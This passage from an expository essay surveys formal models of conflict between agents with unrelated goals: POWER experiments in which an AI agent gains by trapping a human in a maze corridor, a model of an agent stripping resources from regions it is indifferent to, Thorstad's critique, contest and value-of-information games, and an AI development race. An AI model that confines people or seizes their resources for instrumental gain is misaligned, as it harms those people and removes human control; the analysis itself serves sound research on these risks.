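R is an agent's reward at the starting position. V is the total reward it collects from there onwards, when the human follows its frozen policy and the AI follows the policy it learned in response. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their weight by the discount factor γ. The formulas subtract R because an agent's first reward owes nothing to what it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1. (The main text subtracts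 the AI's reward in the human's formula, which is evidently a slip. The technical appendix has the version given here.)

The two formulas measure different things, although they look alike. The AI's POWER is the most it could get against the human's policy, as in Stavrianos's definition for games. The human's POWER is what it gets by keeping the policy it learned before the AI began to pursue a goal. A human that could adapt would do at least as well, and might do better.

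On the 3×3 board, Harris and Suo measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all 81 joint positions. When the agents had identical rewards, the correlation was necessarily 1, because two agents that always receive the same reward at the same time have the same POWER everywhere. The human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). The AI had adapted to the human, so the AI's freedom of movement helped their common goal more than the human's did.

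When the agents had independent rewards, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5. The human did best when it was in the centre, where it had the most moves available, and the AI was in a corner, where the AI had the fewest. The AI also did best in the centre, and the human's position made little difference to it. Positions that were good for one agent therefore tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals weren't opposed and they couldn't bump into each other.

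### Why the AI's freedom costs the human something

Each agent's reward depends on where both agents stand, but each agent controls only its own position. Whenever the AI moves, the rewards on all the cells around the human change.

In a smaller example, each agent has two cells, which makes four joint positions, and every reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the first case, the AI is stuck on one cell, so the human picks the better of two joint positions. The human's expected reward is 0.667, the average of the larger of two such draws. The AI has no choice, so its expected reward is 0.5.

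If the AI can move too, after seeing where the human has gone, it picks the better of two joint positions and has an expected payoff of 0.667. The human doesn't know what the AI wants, so can only pick the cell with the better average over the AI's two possible replies, for an expected payoff of 0.617. Being able to move raises the AI's expected payoff by 0.167 and lowers the human's by 0.05.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, its POWER would depend only on its own position. The AI's movements would then not affect the human's POWER, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all 81 joint positions would be exactly zero. The figure of −0.5 therefore depends on each agent having a stake in where the other one is, as well as on their goals being unrelated, and the experiments make that stake about as large as it could be. Housemates who share a thermostat also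 have a stake in each other's choices, but someone who wants to finish a novel usually doesn't mind which room the neighbours are in.

### Blocking the way

Harris and Suo then moved their agents to a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells, still with independent rewards. They tested agents that could share a cell and agents that couldn't, so that one could block the other's path. They also varied how far ahead the agents looked. With γ = 0.1, an agent hardly considers anything beyond its next move, and with γ = 0.99 it gives nearly full weight to rewards ten steps away. The correlations between the agents' POWER were as follows.

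| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the correlation less negative for short-sighted agents and more negative for far-sighted ones. It affects short-sighted agents mainly by removing one of their next moves when they stand next to each other. Both agents lose a move this way, so both place a lower value on such positions, which brings their valuations closer together.

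A far-sighted AI can benefit from obstructing the human. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in the dead-end corridor at the maze's upper right and the AI is two steps from being able to trap the human there. The human has much less POWER in that position than it would elsewhere. Harris and Suo noticed that signs of this tactic appeared rather abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9, though they didn't publish those runs. Confining the human gives the AI more control over which joint positions occur, even though confinement isn't one of its goals.

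A correlation between the agents' POWER shows whether they prefer the same positions, but not how much either of them loses. In one comparison in the short-sighted maze, the human stays on the same cell while the AI stands either in the corridor beside it or at a junction. When the agents can share a cell, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with the AI at the junction, so the AI's extra options reduce the human's POWER by about 4%. When they can't share a cell, the figures are 0.640 and 0.651. The human has less POWER in both cases than when sharing is allowed, even though the correlation is less negative.

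### How much the result depends on the set-up

The human in these experiments is at an unusual disadvantage because it acts as though the AI were still moving at random, while the AI has learned exactly what the human will do in every position. In the example with two cells each, the human loses 0.05 entirely because it can't predict the AI. If the human knows the AI's rewards and can work out how the AI will reply to each of its moves, it can choose between two known outcomes, as it did when the AI was stuck. It then expects 0.667 again, and the AI still expects 0.667.

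A better-informed human might still lose something on the larger boards, where the AI can cut off its escape. But we can't tell from the experiments how much of the negative correlation comes from the clash over positions and how much from the human's outdated policy. Harris and Suo froze the policy for a practical reason. If both agents kept adapting to each other, they might settle into any of several equilibria, and POWER would have no single value. As a result, we can learn little from the experiments about two evenly matched opponents, or about an AI that is unsure what the human will do. The AI's random movement while the human is learning also matters, since replacing it with a fixed routine in early tests tended to make the human easier to exploit.

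The series also tested how similar the agents' rewards must be before their POWER stops being negatively correlated. On the 3×3 board, the threshold was a reward correlation of about 0.2. To produce that correlation, the experimenters gave the agents identical reward functions in 20% of the draws and independent ones in the other 80%, so no pair had loosely similar goals. Because POWER is an average over the draws, each position's POWER is a weighted average of its values in the two cases. At the threshold, the perfect agreement of a few pairs makes up for the conflict among the rest. If every pair agreed a little instead, the threshold could be different.

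Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and they present only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They say it would be good news if their main finding turned out not to be robust. The results show that agents with independent goals can value each other's confinement, but not how common this is.

### Resources in places nobody cares about

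On the grid, each agent cares where the other one stands. Rivalry can also arise when an agent doesn't care what the other is doing, because the other has something useful. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model of this case.

In this model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. Resources include technology, since owning a machine can make new actions possible.

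The central idea is what the paper calls a cheap lunch. This is a course of action in one region that may need resources to begin with but always gives them back, and at some point yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make and later repay it with a surplus. The paper proves three theorems about cheap lunches:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there doesn't use resources that its best strategy needs elsewhere, then some best strategy takes resources from the region. The agent at least doesn't mind doing so.
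- If those resources would also let it do better in the other regions than it could without them, then every best strategy takes something from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, this still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference, for the agent, between the region's best state and its worst.

Like free information, extra resources never remove an option, so they can't make an agent worse off. An agent that is indifferent to a region gains nothing by leaving its resources there, so it has a reason to take them if they are even slightly useful elsewhere.

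The theorems imply only that the agent takes something. To show an agent stripping a region almost bare, the paper uses a toy world made of bits, each a 0, a 1 or an X. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Spending one unit turns a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and it weights each region by how much it cares about the 1s there.

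Suppose region h reads 1010 and has a weight of 0, while region g reads 0000 and has a weight of 1. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two of the bits in g to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four bits in h, it can turn every bit in g into a 1, for a utility of 4. It therefore leaves h as XXXX, regardless of whether anyone living there was attached to the pattern 1010.

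If the weight of h rises to 2, the agent burns bits in g to fill h with 1s, and h ends as 1111. The inhabitants' pattern disappears again, this time because the agent cares about h but wants something different for it. In this world, the agent leaves a region unchanged only when the region is already as the agent wants it.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only one agent, so nobody in region h can act. The paper acknowledges that the model covers situations with several agents only if the agent can already predict how the others will respond to each of its actions. Their resistance then counts as a loss the agent incurs by taking the resources. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, says the resources must be useful enough to outweigh the losses from extracting them. If the inhabitants can make those losses large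 enough, the agent gains nothing overall by taking their resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent will trade only while trading brings it more than taking by force would. They are replying to some writers who had argued that intelligent agents would cooperate because cooperation is useful for almost any goal. They think their condition favours trade unless the agent is much more powerful than everyone else together. The condition follows from the assumption that the agent maximises its utility, but the model doesn't represent an actual exchange or fight, so it can't be used to work out when force would bring more than trade.

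A powerful agent that can collect energy from the asteroid belt still has a reason to collect it from the Earth too, even though there is much more energy elsewhere, provided that doing so yields more energy than it uses. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold around 100 million more.

This reply is correct within the model, where the agent can act in every region at once. It would be weaker for an agent with limited time or attention, which would start where returns were highest and might not reach the poorer regions for a long time. It also wouldn't apply to an agent that had no use for anything more.

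### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad argues that results of this kind support much weaker conclusions than people have drawn from them. He doubts that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them, because they have several goals at once. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. And even if a wide range of agents did pursue resources, they wouldn't necessarily go far enough to disempower humanity permanently, since most people pursue some money but hardly anyone pursues control of the world.

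The 2026 paper focuses on other theorems, but an earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), applies the criticism to the regional model. Thorstad calls the result about indifferent agents "plausible, but not especially novel". He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He says we still need an argument that powerful agents would be indifferent to humanity in the first place.

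Thorstad regards the theorem about agents that do care about a region as a statement about trade-offs. Any agent will sometimes move resources to where it thinks they will do more good, and most such transfers are harmless. To conclude that a catastrophe will follow, one would have to show that agents are likely to encounter and prefer transfers large enough to ruin a region. Philosophers have long discussed how to block such trade-offs, for instance by limiting how much utility any one region can contribute or by ruling out certain acts altogether. Thorstad adds that the weights given to regions in the toy world are set outside the model. If humans design the agent, they can give their own region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it.

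The last suggestion is too simple. In the example above, an agent that put a larger weight on region h didn't burn it, but still destroyed the pattern that its inhabitants wanted. To protect them, the agent has to want the same states of the region as they do, and a large weight on other states doesn't ensure that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent's preferences will be independent of the inhabitants' because human preferences are complicated. As Thorstad rightly says, the model doesn't support that assumption.

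Thorstad accepts that if an agent is indifferent to a region, has a use for what is there and can take it at a net gain, it will take some of it. He disputes only how often these conditions hold and how much the agent would take. That conditional claim explains how unrelated goals lead to harm, even when the agent has no hostility toward those it harms.

### Fighting over a prize

In both models so far, one side can't respond. When both sides can, they may put effort into taking something from each other, and that effort is itself a loss. Economists study such situations as contests. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) defines a contest as a situation in which players compete for a prize by spending effort they can't get back.

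In the simplest version, two agents compete for a prize worth V. Each agent's share is its own effort divided by the total effort, or half if neither makes any effort. The share can also be read as the agent's probability of winning the whole prize. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson and colleagues, 2018) describes both readings and mentions lobbying for public funds and disputes over land as cases in which the competitors divide the prize.

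Suppose i spends x and j spends y. Then

i's payoff = V × x/(x + y) − x

Suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's, where w represents its attitude towards the other. An agent with w = 1 cares equally about both payoffs, one with w = 0 is indifferent to the other's payoff, and one with a negative w wants the other to lose.

One more unit of effort raises i's share by y/(x + y)². The extra share comes from j, and i counts j's loss with weight w, so the unit is worth only

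(1 − w) × V × y/(x + y)²

to i. Since the unit costs 1, i goes on adding effort until this expression has fallen to 1. The two agents are alike, so in equilibrium they spend the same amount. Setting x = y gives (1 − w)V/(4x) = 1, and so

each spends (1 − w)V/4 and keeps (1 + w)V/4

The amount each keeps is half of the prize minus its own effort. With V = 100:

| w | Each spends | Each keeps | Lost in total |
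|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| −0.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

In every row, each agent gets half of the prize, which it could have had without fighting. Two agents that are indifferent to each other still use up effort worth half of the prize between them, and spite adds to this already large loss. Dividing the prize is a constant-sum game, but the contest as a whole isn't, because both agents lose the effort they put into it. Both would do better by agreeing to split the prize equally.

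The weight w is different from the correlation ρ. For a fixed amount of effort, an agent with w = 0.9 would still rather have each extra unit of the prize than let the other have it. Whenever w is below 1, the agents' utilities are therefore perfectly opposed over the possible ways of dividing the prize, and ρ is −1. A higher w makes them care less about the division. Moving the whole prize from j to i is worth (1 − w)V to i, so the agents fight as agents indifferent to each other would over a prize of that size. When w is 0.9, each of them spends only 2.5.

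### When a fight breaks out at all

According to the formula, agents fight a little even if w is 0.99, because their shares are assumed to depend on the ratio of their efforts. If neither agent makes any effort, the smallest effort by one raises its share from half the prize to all of it, so any agent that prefers its own gain will make that effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considers this a crucial flaw, because real rivals sometimes leave each other in peace, and the weaker side sometimes gives in without a fight.

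He proposes that success may depend on the difference between the efforts instead:

i's share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k measures how much a given advantage in effort matters. Under this rule, an agent that makes no effort still keeps some of what is contested. Hirshleifer expects this rule to suit conflicts with places of refuge, poor information and attackers who tire, and the ratio rule to suit an open battlefield where both sides have full information.

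When neither agent is spending anything, the first unit of effort now gains i about kV/4 rather than half of the prize. With k = 0.04 and V = 100, that is exactly the unit's cost, so two indifferent agents leave each other alone and keep 50 each. Adding the weight w to Hirshleifer's rule, peace is an equilibrium if

(1 − w) × k × V/4 ≤ 1

With the same k, agents with w = 0.5 would stay at peace over prizes worth up to 200, while agents with w = −0.5 would fight over any prize worth more than about 67. So whether rivals with unrelated goals fight depends on how valuable the prize is and how easily effort turns into gains.

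One side may also submit. In Hirshleifer's example, a prize is worth 400 to one agent and 100 to the other, again with k = 0.04. The first agent spends about 66 and the second spends nothing. The second still gets about 7% of the prize, worth 6.7 to it, which is more than it could get by resisting.

In all these contests the prize exists from the start. In later models by Hirshleifer and by Skaperdas and Syropoulos, which Hausken (2016) cites, agents divide their resources between producing things and taking them from each other. In a simple version, each agent has 50 units, and whatever the two don't spend on fighting becomes a common output, which they divide in proportion to their fighting effort. For each w, the equilibrium figures are the same as in the table. Indifferent agents again spend 25 each on the fight and end up with 25 each, but the missing 50 units are now goods they never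 made.

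## When does knowing more leave an agent worse off?

In the contests above, both agents know what the prize is worth and how effort determines their share of it. Real rivals often have to find these things out. By Good's theorem, a lone agent never loses by taking free information, because it can ignore whatever it learns. An agent among others can also ignore what it learns, but the others may not believe that it will. If they know it is informed, they may change their plans in ways that hurt it more than the information helps.

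### An example with two states

Osborne's textbook *An Introduction to Game Theory* (2000) contains a small game in which this happens. Agent i chooses Top or Bottom, and agent j chooses Left, Middle or Right, without seeing each other's choice. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Each cell gives i's payoff and then j's. (Osborne writes j's small payoffs as 2ε and 3ε, where ε can be any number between 0 and 1/2. Here ε is 0.1.)

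| State | i's action | j plays Left | j plays Middle | j plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| 1 | Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

We can think of i as a householder and j as a house-sitter. The householder either locks the valuables away (Top) or leaves them in one of two drawers (Bottom). The house-sitter either looks after the house honestly (Left) or forces open one drawer (Middle) or the other (Right). The state determines which drawer holds the valuables.

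Suppose neither agent knows the state. If i plays Bottom, j gets 2 from Left and an average of 1.5 from either Middle or Right. If i plays Top, j gets 0.2 from Left and an average of 0.15 from either of the others. So Left is best for j whatever i does. Since i can work this out, it plays Bottom, and both agents get 2.

Now suppose j learns the state and i knows that it has. j's best move is now Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, again whatever i does. Bottom would give i nothing, so i plays Top and gets 1, which leaves j with 0.3. If j had learned the state in secret, i would still have played Bottom, and j would have got 3.

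| What j knows | i plays | i gets | j gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bottom | 2 | 2 |
| The state, and i knows that j knows | Top | 1 | 0.3 |
| The state, in secret | Bottom | 0 | 3 |

Remaining ignorant would therefore be worth up to 1.7 to j, provided that i could see that j was ignorant. A promise not to use the information wouldn't work, because i knows that j would gain 1 by breaking the promise if i believed it and played Bottom.

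This can happen even when the agents' values are practically unrelated, as they are here, where ρ is about −0.02 across the twelve cells of the payoff table.

### Being informed and being known to be informed

When j openly gains information, i's beliefs about j change along with j's knowledge. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, therefore argues that we can't measure the value of information by comparing the equilibria of two separate games. Instead, he treats both situations as parts of one larger game in which the players are unsure which situation they are in. He proves that if only one player in such a game receives finer information, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium.

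Suppose that in Osborne's game j learns the state with probability q, and i knows q but not whether j has learned it. An uninformed j still plays Left, and an informed j still forces the correct drawer. Agent i expects 2 × (1 − q) from Bottom and 1 from Top, so it plays Bottom if q is below 1/2.

| Probability that j is informed | i plays | j gets if uninformed | j gets if informed |
|---|---|---|---|
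| Below 1/2 | Bottom | 2 | 3 |
| Above 1/2 | Top | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In both rows, j does better if it is informed. It does worse only when q rises above 1/2, because i then stops trusting it. Its expected payoff falls from 2.49 at q = 0.49 to about 0.25 at q = 0.51. The uninformed j loses too, because i also distrusts it.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar loss in a standard economic model of two firms that sell the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If instead one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own, and the leader knows this, the leader makes 6 units and the follower's best reply is 3. The price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the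 follower only 9.

The follower would like the leader to believe that the follower will make 4 units whatever the leader does. But once the leader has made 6, making 4 would earn the follower only 8, so the leader has no reason to believe it. If the follower had seen the leader's output in secret, the leader would have made 4 units as before. The follower's best reply to 4 is also 4, so its profit would have stayed at 16.

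Economists distinguish between overt information acquisition, which the other players know about, and covert acquisition, which doesn't affect their strategies. Yang (2018) notes in *Relevant Decision Problems and Value of Information* that the distinction makes no difference in models with a continuum of players, where there are so many that no single one affects what the rest do. A small investor in a large market can therefore study a company openly without prompting other investors to change their plans, but a firm that does its research openly can prompt its one main competitor to change its plans.

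Neyman is right that the harm comes from other players knowing what the agent has learned, but his result doesn't rule out harm to an agent that can't learn in secret. When a firm openly hires its rival's former engineers, it changes both what it knows and what the rival believes. To decide whether to hire them, the firm has to compare how well it would do in two different games, one where it hires them and one where it doesn't. Neyman rejects that comparison as a measure of information's value, but the firm still needs it to make the decision.

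### When everyone wants the same outcome

The loss in Osborne's game depends on j wanting something that i would refuse if it could. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. A game belongs to this class if one joint plan for acting on the players' information gives every player at least as high an expected payoff as any other joint plan would.

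If the condition holds, this best combination is an equilibrium, since no player could gain by departing from it. It is also at least as good for every player as any equilibrium reachable with less information. Learning more therefore leaves no player worse off, as long as the players reach the best equilibrium.

Common-interest games always meet the condition. Games with different payoffs for different players can also meet it, as long as the same plan is best for all of them. A high correlation isn't enough. In the earlier example with 98 disasters, ρ was 0.88, but i wanted A and j wanted B, so no outcome was best for both. Osborne's game also has no outcome that is best for both, because i most wants j to be honest and j most wants to open the right drawer.

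Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If no single combination in a set of possible payoffs is best for everyone, then some game with that set of payoffs has a player who strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. The set of possible payoffs therefore can't rule out harm from information, though information doesn't necessarily do harm in every such game.

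Players with identical goals can miss the best equilibrium, like the two friends who both went to the station when they preferred the park. Suppose the friends now choose between the park and a café, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. Meeting in the café is worth 7 to each of them in any weather. Meeting in the park is worth 10 in sunshine and 2 in rain, and missing each other is worth nothing. Without a forecast, the friends do best by meeting in the café, which is worth 7. With a forecast, they can meet in the park when it is sunny and in the café when it rains, which is worth 8.5 on average.

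But the forecast also lets them meet in the park when it rains and in the café when it is sunny. This is an equilibrium too, because neither friend wants to be alone in the sensible place. It is worth 4.5, less than they would get by always going to the café or always to the park. The friends are unlikely to fall into this habit if they can talk to each other, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

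### When one agent's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player constant-sum game, an agent's own information can't hurt it, even if the opponent knows about it. An agent's equilibrium payoff in such a game is also the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. New information gives the agent more ways to play and takes none away, so this guaranteed payoff can't fall. Since the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total, the opponent can't gain.

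Constant-sum games differ from Osborne's game because they don't involve trust. In Osborne's game, i's choice of Bottom benefited j, and j could lose that benefit by becoming informed. An opponent in a constant-sum game never chooses to benefit the agent in equilibrium, so the agent has no such benefit to lose.

Lehrer and Rosenberg show in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (2003) that the only general restriction on the value of one-sided information in constant-sum games is that finer information never lowers the informed player's payoff. Any rule that assigns a payoff to each possible level of that player's information and meets this restriction exactly describes some constant-sum game. A little information might therefore be worth a great deal and a lot more of it add nothing, or the other way round.

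Information that reaches both opponents is different, because each can use it against the other. Dreef and Borm (2003), in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, imagine a poker player who could pay someone to hold up a mirror behind the opponent's back. They ask what the mirror would be worth, and whether that would change if the opponent had one too. In one of their examples, chance selects one of two payoff tables before play begins, and each player may or may not know which. The first player's average winnings are as follows.

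| | Second player uninformed | Second player informed |
|---|---|---|
| First player uninformed | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| First player informed | 2.79 | 2.14 |

Learning which table applies is worth 0.29 to the first player and 0.64 to the second, whether or not the other player knows, so each should accept the information if it is free. But if both accept it, the first player ends up 0.36 worse off than if neither had. The first player should therefore oppose a public announcement but accept a private tip.

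Lehrer and Rosenberg find that a public announcement in a constant-sum game can affect a player's payoff in almost any way, as long as the payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one for each thing the announcement might reveal. As the announcement becomes more detailed, it can switch repeatedly between helping and harming the same player.

### When the agents agree in part

Between these extremes, both agents can lose from information that each has good reason to want. Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, describe two rock bands in the same city that must each play either today or tomorrow. A storm will hit on one of the two days, with equal probability, and keep most fans at home. If both bands play on the dry day, each earns $1 million. If they play on different days, the one on the dry day earns $2.6 million and the other loses $100,000. If both play in the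 storm, each loses $300,000.

If neither band knows when the storm is coming, they can settle on different days and expect $1.25 million each. This is an equilibrium, since a band that moved to the other's day would expect only $350,000. A band that knows the forecast will always play on the dry day. The expected earnings, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Who knows the forecast | Band 1 | Band 2 |
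|---|---|---|
| Neither, and they play on different days | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Only Band 1 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Band 1 gains $550,000 by learning the forecast, while Band 2 loses $800,000. Band 2 can recover most of its loss by learning the forecast too, but then both bands earn less than they did when neither knew. Their ignorance had kept them apart, and the forecast brings them into competition for the same day. (Public news can do similar damage to an agreement, such as an insurance contract, that suits both sides only while neither knows what will happen.)

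The comparison depends on what the bands would have done without the forecast. If they had no way to settle on different days and each picked a day by tossing a coin, each would expect only $800,000. In that case, a public forecast would make both better off.

Bertschinger and colleagues try to find out how general such losses are. They describe a game by a list of parameters, which can include how noisy each player's signals are, and they consider what happens when these parameters change slightly. For a given small change,

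marginal value of information = (change in the player's expected utility) / (change in the player's information)

They measure information by how much, on average, a signal changes the probabilities that the player assigns to whatever it wants to know. Their main result is that, in all but exceptional cases, every game can have a negative marginal value of information, meaning that some small change gives the player more information and a lower payoff. They also work out when a change can leave every player less informed but better off.

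The idea behind the result is geometric. Utility and information both depend on several parameters. Unless the two rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some change to the parameters raises information and lowers utility.

However, the result holds only if nothing constrains in advance how the parameters may change. This matters because, without such constraints, even a lone agent can "lose" by gaining information. In the first example, the farmer's forecast was right 70% of the time in both wet and dry years. It carries about 0.114 bits of information about the weather, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and gives the farmer an expected utility of 5.38. A forecast that is right in 90% of wet years but only 50% of dry ones carries more information, about 0.137 bits, but gives the farmer an expected utility of only 5.26.

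This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the farmer replaced one forecast with another instead of gaining a second one. A lone agent can't lose if the only change is to remove noise from an existing signal, as the statistician David Blackwell proved in work that Bertschinger and colleagues start from. A player in a game can lose even then, as the follower did by seeing the leader's output. Cases like the follower's are therefore better evidence that games make information dangerous than the general theorem is, because some of the losses the theorem covers don't involve other players.

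### Do people avoid harmful information?

Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, tested whether knowing more can leave an agent worse off, using a first-price auction. Two bidders each submit a secret bid, and the higher bidder wins the object and pays their bid. The winner's profit is the object's value to them minus that bid.

Suppose the object is worth 65 to one bidder and 63 to the other. If both know this, the second can bid up to 63 without making a loss, so the first has to bid slightly more and earns only about 2. If each knows only their own value, both will bid below it in the hope of a larger profit. In theory, not knowing each other's values raises average profits when those values tend to be close together and the bidders don't know what range they come from. If the values are independent draws from a range that everyone knows, average profits are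 the same whether or not the bidders know each other's values.

The results of the experiment, run at the University of California, Berkeley, cover 105 people. Each played ten rounds against a new opponent each time, without being told about earlier bids. Before starting, they said whether they would rather see both values or only their own, and how much that preference was worth to them, up to $10. They were then randomly assigned a version. They paid the amount they had named if they got the version they wanted, and received that amount if they didn't.

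Average profits per person were as follows.

| | Both values known | Only own value known |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 5.91 | 8.04 |
| First round | 8.30 | 14.93 |
| Last round | 4.08 | 9.73 |

The information reduced profits by about a quarter, but most people still wanted it. Jamison and Karlan say that about half did, but the figure in their results table is 72 out of 105. These 72 people's profits averaged 5.59 when they got the information and 8.01 when they didn't.

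Jamison and Karlan suggest that these people disliked ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds. Earlier in the session, everyone had chosen between bets on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls and one with an unknown mix. Those who avoided the unknown urn were more likely to want to see both values, although the correlation was only 0.23. People who tended to bid in multiples of 5 or 10 were also more likely to want to see both, which may mean that some people chose the information to avoid having to think.

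The experiment confirms the direction of the theory's prediction better than its size. With both values known, bidding as the theory predicts would have given an average profit of only about 2.9 for the values used, roughly half of what participants earned. Participants stated their preference before they had ever played the auction, and they got no feedback that might have changed their minds. A referee suggested repeating the experiment with feedback to help distinguish a preference for information from a simple mistake. The two bidders always learned each other's values together, so the result is about public information, not about what one bidder could gain by privately learning the other's value.

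### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

In the auction, the bidders' losses went to the seller. In a race to develop a dangerous technology, what the competitors know about one another can also increase the risk to everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model works like this:

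1. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that capability matters more to the race compared with precautions.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down.
3. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. With probability s the AI is safe, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
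4. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

The teams' enmity is e. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the three possible outcomes are a safe win for one team, a safe win for the other, and a disaster. Across these outcomes, ρ falls from 1 when e is 0 to 0.5 when e is 0.5, and to −0.5 when e is 1.

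The model has three information conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or all teams know everyone's. With two teams, the equilibrium safety levels are as follows, with any value above 1 treated as 1.

| What the teams know | Safety level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | μ / (2e) |
| Their own capability | c / (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | (the leader's capability advantage) / e |

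When the teams know nothing, they choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers s slightly, its AI is less safe in the half of cases where it wins, but its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to the team. The two effects balance when 1/2 = e × s/μ, which gives the formula in the first row.

When both capabilities are known, a leader that is ahead by d and chooses safety level s can lose only if the other team chooses a level below s − d. Winning that way would be worth less than s − d to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The other team therefore has no reason to cut its precautions as long as s − d is at most (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s being at most d/e. So d/e is the highest safety level the leader can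 choose without giving its rival a reason to cut precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can be perfectly safe, but one that is ahead by only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% risk of disaster.

Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the following risks of disaster.

| μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
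|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity makes the race more dangerous because a team that doesn't want its rival to win has more to gain by taking risks to prevent it. If the teams didn't care who won, neither would have a reason to give up safety for speed.

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team can learn that it has little to lose. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning anyway, so it puts a lot at stake by cutting its precautions. If it knows it is weak, it will rarely win by being careful, so it takes more risk. Slightly stronger teams then have to take more risk to stay ahead of it, and so on upwards. As a result, with private information and a μ of 1, the risk stays above 33% however small the enmity is, as long as it isn't zero.

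More information also leaves the teams worse off, since each team's expected payoff is (1 − e/2) times the probability that the AI is safe. With a μ of 2 and an enmity e of 1, this payoff is 0.50 if they know neither team's capability, 0.33 if each knows only its own, and 0.29 if each knows both. But a team would still want to learn its position in secret, because it could always keep the safety level it had already chosen.

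Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. In the cases in the table, it is always lowest when the teams know nothing. Public knowledge can be more or less dangerous than private knowledge, depending on the values in the model. In the first row of the table, the teams are safer knowing both capabilities than only their own, because a leader that can see it is far ahead has no need to hurry. Publishing the teams' capabilities would therefore reduce the risk if one team had a long lead and increase it if the teams were close.

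The model also covers only one race with a single winner. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues study races in which developers repeatedly choose whether to follow safety precautions, and may suffer setbacks if they don't. When victory is close, developers who ignore precautions tend to win, leaving society worse off. But each developer's interests conflict with society's only under certain combinations of risk and timing. In long races, under some conditions, society would benefit if developers took more risks than they do.

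## How much will an agent learn and reveal when others partly share its values?

The bidders, bands and racing teams described above received their information from outside. More often, an agent has to decide how much effort to put into learning, and then how much of what it learned to share. Both decisions depend on what it expects others to do with the information. A surveyor who expects the client to ignore the report won't inspect the roof very carefully, and one who hopes to win the repair contract may exaggerate the damage.

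### Who bothers to find out?

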